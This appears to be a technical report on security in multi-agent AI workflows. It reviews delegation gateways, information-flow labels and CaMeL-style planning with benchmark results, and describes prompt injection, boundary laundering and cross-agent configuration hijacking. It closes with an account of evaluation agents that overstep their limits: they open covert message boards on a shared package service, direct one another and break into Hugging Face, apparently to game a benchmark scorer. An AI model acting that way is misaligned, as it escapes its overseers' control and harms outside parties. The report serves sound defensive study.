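When the report writer reads the report, the gateway adds "read confidential" to the session's history and 0.40 to the amount used. The report writer then tries to email a supplier. Email is in its scope and the remaining 0.80 is enough, but the gateway refuses because the email would complete a prohibited pair. The history belongs to the session, so the gateway would also refuse if one agent had read the report and another had tried to send the email.

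A prohibited pair applies in either order. If the report writer emails the supplier first, the gateway will block it from reading the report afterwards, although that sequence couldn't have leaked the report. Muruaga also allows longer prohibited sequences, in which order does matter. These catch an agent that reads a file, copies it to a place that looks harmless, and then has it sent from there.

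Under a second theorem, no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of pairs covers every such outcome and the gateway handles requests one at a time. The first condition is demanding, since removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft on one benchmark from 0% to 39.9%.

A task's declared purpose can also lift the prohibition on a pair of actions. If the finance manager's session explicitly authorises both reading confidential data and sending external mail, the gateway allows the pair for that session. Many useful tasks need both actions, so some such exception is unavoidable, but it removes the protection from the sessions where a leak is easiest. The longer sequences have no such exception.

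### The six checks on each request

The pair rule is part of one of six checks, and a request has to pass them all:

1. The agent making the request has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The request is within the agent's scope, completes no prohibited combination and fits the budget.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it from another session.
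4. If the action's impact score is above a threshold, somebody has approved that exact action with those exact details, and nobody has used the approval before.
5. The gateway can write to the log. If it can't, it refuses the action.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

The last check works only if someone has declared a purpose. Otherwise, the gateway relies on the other five checks. An operator can also set the last check to log a mismatch but allow the action, so a reviewer needs to know which setting is in force.

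### What the evaluation supports

Muruaga evaluated APC on 3,154 instances, mostly from public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an agent does office, banking, travel and chat tasks while an attacker tries to divert it. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench supply more attacks. For the main AgentDojo test, he simulated a model completely under an attacker's control by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, rather than waiting for a model to fall for an attack.

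| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

Inserting the calls is a reasonable way to test a gateway, because the result doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is tricked. But the attack always arrives at the same point and in a single step, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who spreads the work over many turns or learns from refusals. Muruaga also wrote 23 adaptive attacks himself, with 43 variants. One that got through read a file in one session and sent it in another, which worked because APC's history covers only a single session.

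Eighteen of the 609 AgentDojo cases succeeded. In fourteen, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, usually creating a calendar entry, and the gateway allowed it because it doesn't examine the details of a call. The other four succeeded because nobody had listed reading and deleting as a prohibited pair. The 60.4% for direct harm comes from attacks that need only one permitted action. In the invoice workflow, paying a fraudster's account would be such an attack if the payer is allowed to make payments and nobody has restricted the recipients.

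The protection also lowered the agent's task completion rate. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In banking, the stricter setting reduced the rate from 68.8% to 50.0%.

These results provide little evidence about delegation. AgentDojo, which tests a single agent with tools, accounts for about half of the 3,154 instances, and some of its cases are counted in both the security and usefulness tests. Muruaga also compared APC with Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a written policy. Progent also stopped all the attacks in that comparison and completed slightly more tasks, although it does not narrow authority from one agent to the next the way APC does.

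The evidence on delegation consists of 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. They include attempts to widen a scope, exceed a budget or combine actions across agents. The gateway made the expected decision in all 99, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76. Muruaga designed the scenarios to test his own code, so they show that the program follows the rules he wrote. Nobody has yet shown how much APC reduces harm, or how much work it blocks, when real models delegate to one another.

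### DelegateGuard: a purpose and a list of destinations

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) narrows authority in a similar way but controls leaks differently. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many further times it may delegate. A subagent's grant can't exceed its parent's in any of these, and the number of further delegations must fall with each delegation. DelegateGuard stops a leak by leaving the outside destination off the subagent's list, and has no prohibited pairs or damage budget.

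In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and an orchestrator delegates the formatting to another agent. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the formatting agent to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address. The agent is allowed to send its work only to the user, so the software blocks the transfer. The agent also can't create a helper with access to that address.

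When somebody revokes a grant in DelegateGuard, every grant below it also stops working. This matters when a queued subagent starts after the user has cancelled the task. DelegateGuard refused all five requests from subagents in this situation, while a plain list of allowed destinations let them through. Revoking all the lower grants may remove too much access if several orchestrators share a subagent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid.

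In the main tests, two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. Each of those actions broke a stated rule, so this is again a check that the code works as designed. In a harder test with longer conversations, leaks fell from 38 of 45 runs to 9, all in a code-review task whose legitimate output was a publicly visible comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that permissions alone can't prevent such leaks. If an agent may post to a public place, software that ignores the content can't tell a harmless comment from a stolen secret. Blocking every message that contained the secret stopped the leaks, but also prevented 80% of the legitimate tasks in a related test.

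The researchers' most useful result for a reviewer is that a badly written grant can let attacks succeed even when the software enforces its rules correctly. With minimal grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grants for convenience, 30 succeeded.

### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced an action

Both APC and DelegateGuard pass authority down from the person who asked for the work. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also checks the permissions of the people whose material the agent has read. It permits an action only if every person or agent that influenced the action would be allowed to perform it. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report that Ben wrote. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben may edit that record. If the report came from an outsider, the software would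 refuse the update, whether or not the report contained an attack.

The rule fits some tasks better than others. Applied literally, it would stop the invoice workflow from paying anybody, because suppliers write the invoices and have no right to make payments from the company's account. An agent can sometimes avoid this kind of problem by taking a sensitive action before it reads an outsider's document, or by reading the document in an isolated branch. But the invoice workflow can't make the payment first, because a payment has to come after its invoice.

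Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that, under five assumptions, no action bypasses the rule. The software must monitor every action, apply the rule correctly, identify the influencing parties, and recheck permissions at the moment of acting. It also needs an accurate record of everything that influenced the model, which is probably the hardest to achieve. In their example, a hostile relay passes on one trusted message and suppresses another. This changes the agent's decision, but the record lists only the author of the message that arrived. The evidence so far is limited to finite models and to benchmark runs in which agents only read data. Conflux specifies how delegation should work but doesn't yet enable it in running software.

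### Delegation with no orchestrator

Hop-by-hop delegation lacks the single place that an orchestrator or its gateway provides for calculating scopes and keeping count. Each agent does the part of a task it can, decides what remains, and chooses which agent gets it next. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) put one malicious agent into a team of four that works this way.

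The malicious agent could always make the final answer wrong when the task reached it, either by answering falsely or by rewriting the user's request. Other attacks increased the text the models processed by up to 7.7 times and the running time by up to 3.2 times. The malicious agent also obtained up to 94% of the relevant past tasks in another agent's memory just by asking. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, about 70% of tasks reached the malicious agent, so the rates over all tasks would be lower.

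Laws and colleagues defend against this with a signed record. The user signs the task, a list of agents that may work on it, and a deadline. Each agent signs what it did and what it passed on, and includes a fingerprint of the previous message, so nobody can alter or remove an earlier step unnoticed. Every agent checks the record before accepting work. These checks caught four of the thirteen kinds of attack while the task was still running, including attempts to rewrite the request.

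For the rest, an auditor examines the record afterwards, using a language model to judge whether an agent behaved badly within the rules. The auditor's blame included the malicious agent in 98% of cases, counting those in which it could only narrow the blame to two agents. The language model was told in advance that an attack had happened, so this figure doesn't show how often the auditor would accuse an agent after an honest run. The method also assumes that malicious agents don't work together.

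The list of permitted agents stays the same at every hop, and the protocol does not reduce what each agent can do with its own tools. Like token exchange, the signed record helps establish who was responsible, but limiting the damage while the task runs still requires scopes.

### What a reviewer can demand for each delegation link

For the link from the orchestrator to the payer, a reviewer can ask for the following before the run:

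- The payer's actual permissions, set beside the orchestrator's. Anything the payer has and the orchestrator lacks is a fault, and identical lists need a reason.
- A test in which a script takes the payer's place and attempts a forbidden payment. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph with a scripted agent, and it is a better test than asking the model, because a model's refusal doesn't show that anything else would have stopped the payment.
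- The prohibited combinations, along with any that the declared purpose of this run switches off.
- The name of whoever approved each outside destination. For the payer, that means each bank account as well as each email address.
- One spending total shared by all subagents. The reviewer can have the orchestrator use up most of it, delegate, and check that the new subagent doesn't start again from zero.
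- The number of further delegations allowed. The payer has no obvious need for any, so its limit should be zero.
- A test in which somebody revokes the orchestrator's grant while the payer is waiting. The payer's next call should fail. As Zhou and Zhang note, revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has already received, so the company also needs a way to stop payments already at the bank.

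## Untrusted content passed between agents: a four-agent pipeline

An agent with narrow permissions can still act on false information. In the invoice workflow, the payer could stay within its scope and spending limit and still pay a fraudster, because a supplier's email contained a false account number and every agent passed it on unchanged.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tracked hostile content through a four-agent workflow. They recorded separately whether an attack got past the reviewing agent and whether a harmful action then took place.

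### The pipeline and its two checks

A supervisor, which is ordinary code, calls the other three agents in a fixed order. The researcher retrieves documents and summarises them, the validator approves or rejects the requested action, and the executor carries out what the validator approved. All four read and write one shared record of the run. The researcher and the validator use the same language model, a version of Google's Gemma 4.

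The executor works in a sandbox on a table of 1,000 email headers from the energy company Enron's archive. The sandbox records actual changes to the database and files, so the team didn't have to rely on an agent's account of what it did.

Before it acts, the executor requires a signed, single-use token that covers one task and its resources. It also consults a separate program, the "policy oracle", which looks up whether the policy permits that action on those resources. The policy oracle never reads the retrieved documents.

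The team tried two attacks. In the first, called memory poisoning, they replaced the validator with a routine that forges an approval every time, and gave it the secret key used to sign the tokens. In the second, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a false claim that somebody had already approved the task. The validator then read the researcher agent's summary with no information about where it came from.

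They ran each attack three times on 60 tasks, of which 24 were unsafe, with both checks switched off and then with both on.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Validator's review bypassed on unsafe tasks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
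| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The 100% bypass rate is expected, since the replaced validator never reviewed anything. The useful result is that the executor still refused every unsafe action. Someone who counted only harmful actions would have found none and missed that the validator was approving everything.

The second attack got no unsafe tasks approved, but it stopped about half of the legitimate work. The validator treated the forged approval as suspicious and rejected safe tasks along with unsafe ones. The executor's checks can't explain the fall from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they can only block tasks the validator already approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the fall to variation in the validator's judgement.

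### Signatures, policies and attackers with the key

Safin and colleagues describe attackers of increasing strength but tested only the strongest, who holds the signing key. Against that attacker, the token check alone was no better than no checks, because the attacker could sign a valid token. The policy oracle alone stopped as much as both checks together. Tokens may well stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the experiment didn't include one.

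In the main runs, the policy was a copy of the answer key that the team used to mark tasks as safe or unsafe, so a perfect score showed only that the code enforced the policy. The team then wrote a separate list of permitted actions without using the answer key, and again no unsafe action got through. This is better evidence, but the same people wrote both lists, and the second agreed with the answer key on all 60 tasks. A company's first policy probably won't be that accurate.

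To recover the blocked work, the team also added an observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims of prior approval from the researcher's summary before the validator reads it. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator also approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the executor blocked those. The forged approvals were very conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues warn against expecting the same results with an attacker who adapts.

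### Why a second reader is not an independent check

An honest agent's accurate summary of a deceptive document is no more trustworthy than the document. It may look more trustworthy, though, because it comes from another agent in the pipeline and leaves out clues to the deception. The weaker model's reports often left out such clues in Wang and Mannby's experiments.

A validator that reads the same summary as the first agent can notice a contradiction or a clumsy injection, as Safin and colleagues' validator did, but it has the same reason to believe a plausible false statement. The two agents are more likely to make the same mistakes if they use the same model.

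In the invoice workflow, a validator with the original email can confirm that the reader copied the account number correctly, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. To check ownership, it needs a source that the email's author couldn't have written, such as the supplier record in the ledger.

### Labels that follow the data

The software also needs to track where each piece of information came from after several agents have processed it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which does this with two labels on each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read it, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted.

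When an agent combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose A, B and C may read a ledger entry, and B, C and D may read a contract:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Only B and C may therefore read a note that draws on both the ledger entry and the contract. A may read the ledger entry but not the note, which might reveal something from the contract.

Integrity works in the opposite direction, because one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. In this example, everyone in the group may read the supplier's email, but its contents are untrusted.

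| Item | Who may read it | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ledger entry | A, B, C | Trusted |
| Contract | B, C, D | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | A, B, C, D | Untrusted |
| Note from the ledger and contract | B, C | Trusted |
| Note from all three | B, C | Untrusted |

Content is untrusted if an outsider could have influenced it, even if it is true, and it stays untrusted when it is reworded or summarised. FIDES cannot determine which sentences influenced a model's answer, so it treats the answer as influenced by everything in the model's input.

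Ordinary code then applies two rules before a tool call. A consequential action is allowed only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and information may be sent only to people on that information's list of permitted readers. So the code would block an email sending the note to A, however the agent came to propose it.

These rules soon stop most of a simple agent's work, because a single untrusted email taints everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the agent only the variables' names. The agent can use a tool to send a variable's contents to a colleague without reading them. If it needs a summary, it calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the summary in another untrusted variable.

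Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and concluded that no attack succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules. But they did not count attacks that only altered the text an agent wrote, and in a pipeline the next agent would read that text.

The rules greatly reduced task completion on these older models. Averaged over the benchmark's four environments, an unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks when nobody attacked it. With the rules in force, the same simple agent completed 42% and FIDES completed 50%. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 widened FIDES's lead over the simple agent to 16 points. Many of the blocked banking tasks involved reading a file and acting on its instructions, which is similar to what the invoice workflow does.

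The labels also miss some leaks because they track copied data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent writes to an outsider only when the ledger shows a debt, receiving a message reveals the debt, regardless of the message's content.

### What can restore trust

Some tasks, such as paying an invoice, require letting untrusted data affect a consequential action. Someone therefore has to decide that a particular value is safe to use for a particular purpose. Security researchers call this endorsement.

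Costa and colleagues propose basing the decision to let an agent act on an untrusted value partly on how much information the value can carry. For example, an agent that needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may allow the agent to act on it because one bit is too small to contain an injected instruction. They left this feature out of the version of FIDES they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so the results don't show how well it works.

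But an attacker who can't insert a command may still be able to turn a "no" into a "yes", as in Zhou and Zhang's draft-approval example.

Checking the value against an authoritative record gives stronger protection. In the invoice workflow, the reader could extract a supplier number and nothing else about the recipient. Ordinary code would then use that number to look up the bank account in the ledger. The account on the invoice would never reach the payer, even if every agent accepted it as genuine.

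The invoice still determines which record the code looks up, so a false supplier number could send the money to another genuine supplier. The amount needs its own check, perhaps against a purchase order. The record itself may also be wrong if a clerk or another agent changed the supplier's bank details earlier because of an email, so the reviewer has to ask who can change the record and on what evidence.

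### CaMeL: a plan that outside data can't rewrite

CaMeL extends the idea of hiding untrusted data by fixing the agent's plan before any of that data arrives. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a program that states which tools to call and under what conditions. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages, and its answers go into the program's variables without being shown to the planning model. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

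A hostile email can thus distort a summary, but it can't add a payment to a program that doesn't contain one. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this no longer holds when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together.

In the demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. A database agent fetches the records, and one of them contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent follow the same programs as they would without the instruction, as CaMeL is designed to ensure.

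The orchestrator's program then inserts the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treats any request from the orchestrator as coming from its user, so its planning model processes the injected sentence as part of its instructions. The model writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering".

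They also prove that the problem is general for agents that call one another as tools. An agent that reads untrusted text can pass it to a subagent as part of an instruction. If the agent has only a parent, it can return the text, and the parent can include it in a second request to the same agent. Either way, some ordinary user request will let untrusted text shape an agent's plan, unless the system restricts what agents may put in their requests to each other.

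The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a plain-language instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which that model can't see. The software rejects any instruction that depends even partly on a tool's output, and it preserves the record of each variable's origin as the variable moves between agents. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the attached text to the attached recipient, and the applicant summary would be passed as a variable.

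The team tested this on AgentDojo, with its tools split among subagents as in their tests of undefended models.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
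| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 exclude tasks it refused. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model, and every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents was a case of boundary laundering.

There were only about nine of those among more than 4,700 cases, so nearly all the measured benefit came from putting CaMeL in each agent. The proof and the demonstration therefore support multi-CaMeL more strongly than these rates do. The benchmark's attacks come from a test for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the boundary would probably do better.

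On the industrial maintenance benchmark used by Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 3.2 points more than CaMeL did, which they call modest. In the table above, the extra drop was 13 to 16 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5, a user would give up about a fifth of the tasks for protection against attacks that never succeeded in this test. That could still be worthwhile for a workflow that moves money, since real attackers can adapt.

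### Correct steps on false values

Multi-CaMeL keeps outsiders from adding steps to the plan, but it doesn't make the values in the plan's steps correct. One of the runs that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success shows this.

The user wanted Dora and Eve to get feedback on their websites, and said that Dora would first need an invitation to Slack. Both websites contained an injected instruction, which the system ignored. The steps ran properly, but the messages were made up. The orchestrator's program already contained the feedback, including praise for Dora's clean design, before any agent had opened her page.

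The same program took Dora's email address from her website and sent it an invitation to the company's Slack workspace. The address was hers in the test, but if somebody had changed it on the page, the program would have invited a stranger while still following the plan at every step.

Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the invoice program pays when the matcher returns "match" and asks a person otherwise, a false "match" causes a payment without changing the program.

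Subagents can return the wrong data even without an attack. In the maintenance tests, subagents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The parent's program was already fixed, so it could continue without detecting the substitution.

CaMeL can enforce policies on the values in a call, such as requiring that a bank account come from the ledger. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such policies, partly because the results would have depended on which ones they chose. The current software also misses some indirect dependencies, where an untrusted condition determines which value a variable receives. The proof that multi-CaMeL works covers only a tree in which each subagent has one parent, not peers, loops or shared memory.

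### Configuration files that several coding agents can change

A shared file can connect agents unintentionally. Programmers often use two or more coding agents on the same project, perhaps so that one can review the other's work. These agents commonly keep their settings and standing instructions in files, and some of those files are inside the project, where other agents can write to them.

In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* how an injected instruction can hijack one coding agent and make it alter another's configuration. When the programmer next uses the second agent, it loads the altered settings and runs code the attacker chose. The second agent could then change the first agent's settings.

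After Rehberger reported attacks in which agents changed their own settings, some vendors stopped agents from doing so without permission. But Willison (2025) pointed out that this protection fails when several agents share a system, because each can change the others' settings.

The first agent writes a file that looks like ordinary data, and the second agent treats the file as a statement of its own powers. No agent delegates anything and no message passes between them, so a diagram that showed only calls and messages would omit this link. Multi-CaMeL's two-part requests wouldn't cover it either.

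Rehberger recommends keeping each agent's configuration files where other agents can't easily reach them, and having agents propose changes to those files instead of editing them directly. He reported his demonstration to Microsoft, which didn't consider it severe enough for an immediate fix. His post shows that the attack worked on the products of the time, but not how often it would succeed, and vendors may have changed their defaults since.

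### Errors that nobody planted

False information also spreads through workflows with no attacker. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts studied about 150 runs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used these categories to label failures in the full collection.

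In one run, an agent in charge of a phone had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and kept trying to log in with a username in the wrong format. In another run, a system produced a chess program that didn't follow the rules of chess. The system reviewed the program, but only checked things like whether the code compiled.

System design problems, such as repeated steps and agents that don't recognise when they have finished, made up about 44% of the failures. Breakdowns between agents made up 32%, and poor checking or stopping too early made up 24%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the work, based on just over 200 runs, found shares of 42%, 37% and 21%. The order of the three categories stayed the same as the number of runs grew, which is mildly reassuring.

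Agents withheld information outright, as in the login case, in under 1% of failures. They more often went ahead on a wrong assumption without asking (6.8%) or did something that didn't match their own reasoning (13.2%). Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved one system's success rate by 15.6%. Overall failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are probably too high for current systems.

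Newer models still rarely check what another agent tells them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. The whole team could accept a false report like this and never try again. In a legal task, the final document stated that an expert's report had not been provided, but another agent had the report and nobody had asked for it.

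The agents in these runs worked for different people or organisations and kept their files private, so some of them couldn't have checked a claim directly, but they could have asked for the original. A company that runs all its own agents has less reason to leave claims unchecked. Some tasks also lost a price ceiling or an approval requirement when they were delegated, the same kind of loss that Sun and colleagues measured in summaries.

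A fixed order of agents doesn't prevent this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later stages produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

The ledger lookup in the invoice workflow would catch a misread account number as well as a forged one, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. A reviewer can test it before the run by giving the reader an invoice with one wrong digit in the account number and checking which account the payer tries to use.

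## Agents assumed to be separate: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Testing the invoice workflow with a wrong digit checks a link the company already knows about, but sometimes a reviewer has to check that agents have no link at all. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, and about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another. Roughly 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

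### The evaluation and the shared package service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure a model's full ability, it turns off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

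According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container with no direct access to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. Many workloads shared the same Artifactory credential, which let agents write files as well as fetch them.

Artifactory was therefore shared state, although OpenAI thought of it as a source of packages. A dependency graph based on the intended design would have shown an arrow from Artifactory to each agent and none back. A graph recovered from the agents' source code would probably have missed the return arrows too, because they came from Artifactory's permissions.

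### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such notes, along with some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
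| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic takes Artifactory down, and OpenAI blocks the weaknesses it has found and rebuilds the service, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to connect its agents to the attack, and it informs Hugging Face |
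| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI's staff had seen the separation fail twice before the July evaluations began. When Artifactory went down in July, responders opened a security incident, found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service, and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed once OpenAI had dealt with the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely accepts this, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

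Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages but didn't change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first board. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. OpenAI believes this behaviour started as a side effect of training agents to collaborate when they have a tool for it.

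OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### METR's figures and its reading of the motive

OpenAI invited METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days on OpenAI's premises. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% took part in it, some perhaps only briefly.

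OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any claims about motives.

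Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Early accounts had described them as looking for answers, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that they wanted solutions from Hugging Face's datasets to pass the benchmark. But the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They had also read the benchmark's paper, and believed that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag they had.

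The evidence comes mostly from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60% and solutions or records to about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

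I would treat the scorer as the more likely main motive, without much confidence.

Hiding the benchmark's answers better wouldn't have removed the reason for the attack, because many of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

### How messages changed what agents did

On 11 July, many of the board's agents joined the attack instead of carrying on with their own tasks. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent posted a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers.

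Agents also began to direct one another. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of that work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Nobody at OpenAI had made it an orchestrator or authorised these control dependencies, which arose through an unplanned data channel.

OpenAI describes a case in which an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting that its instructions didn't cover real outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no authority to approve the action.

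After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents started to sign their messages cryptographically, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A signature can show which agent wrote "GO", but not whether that agent was entitled to write it. Laws and colleagues propose a record that starts with a task signed by the user, but nothing on this board started that way.

Agents sometimes held back because of messages on the board. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access and proposed this on the board. Another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A few agents read the board and refused to take part in the hacking. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

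Because this was not a controlled experiment, there is no comparable group of agents that never saw the board. The agents that found it tended to have impossible tasks and long running times, and some might have attacked outside systems even without it. The best evidence that the messages mattered is that some agents ran trials likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do.

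### What a reviewer could have known before the run

A reviewer could have listed every service the containers could reach, and then everything those services could reach. The containers had no direct internet access, but Artifactory did, so a path to the internet existed if Artifactory failed. The reviewer could have found that path without knowing how Artifactory might fail.

The same list could have shown which services the agents could write to. In May, agents posted notes using the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. In July, posting on the main board required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. A reviewer would have discovered this by trying to write to Artifactory, but not by asking what it was for.

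That suggests a direct test of separation, in which a script in one container leaves a harmless marker in every service it can reach and a script in a second container looks for those markers. The second script should also look for traces the first left unintentionally, because the July agents first noticed each other through ordinary package downloads. The company in the invoice example could use the same test if it ran separate copies of its workflow for two clients.

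A script checks only the channels its author thought of, so a stronger test would ask two agents to find each other. OpenAI would have had to repeat the test after rebuilding Artifactory, because agents were using a new channel within three days of the rebuild.

The reviewer could also have limited how many agents ran at once and for how long. A store that all agents can read and write connects every pair of them, so 50 agents have 1,225 possible links and 1,200 agents have 719,400. A limit would probably have made the attack smaller, but it might not have prevented the board from forming, since 53 agents were posting there within three hours of its first message. Nobody has tested what number would have been safe.

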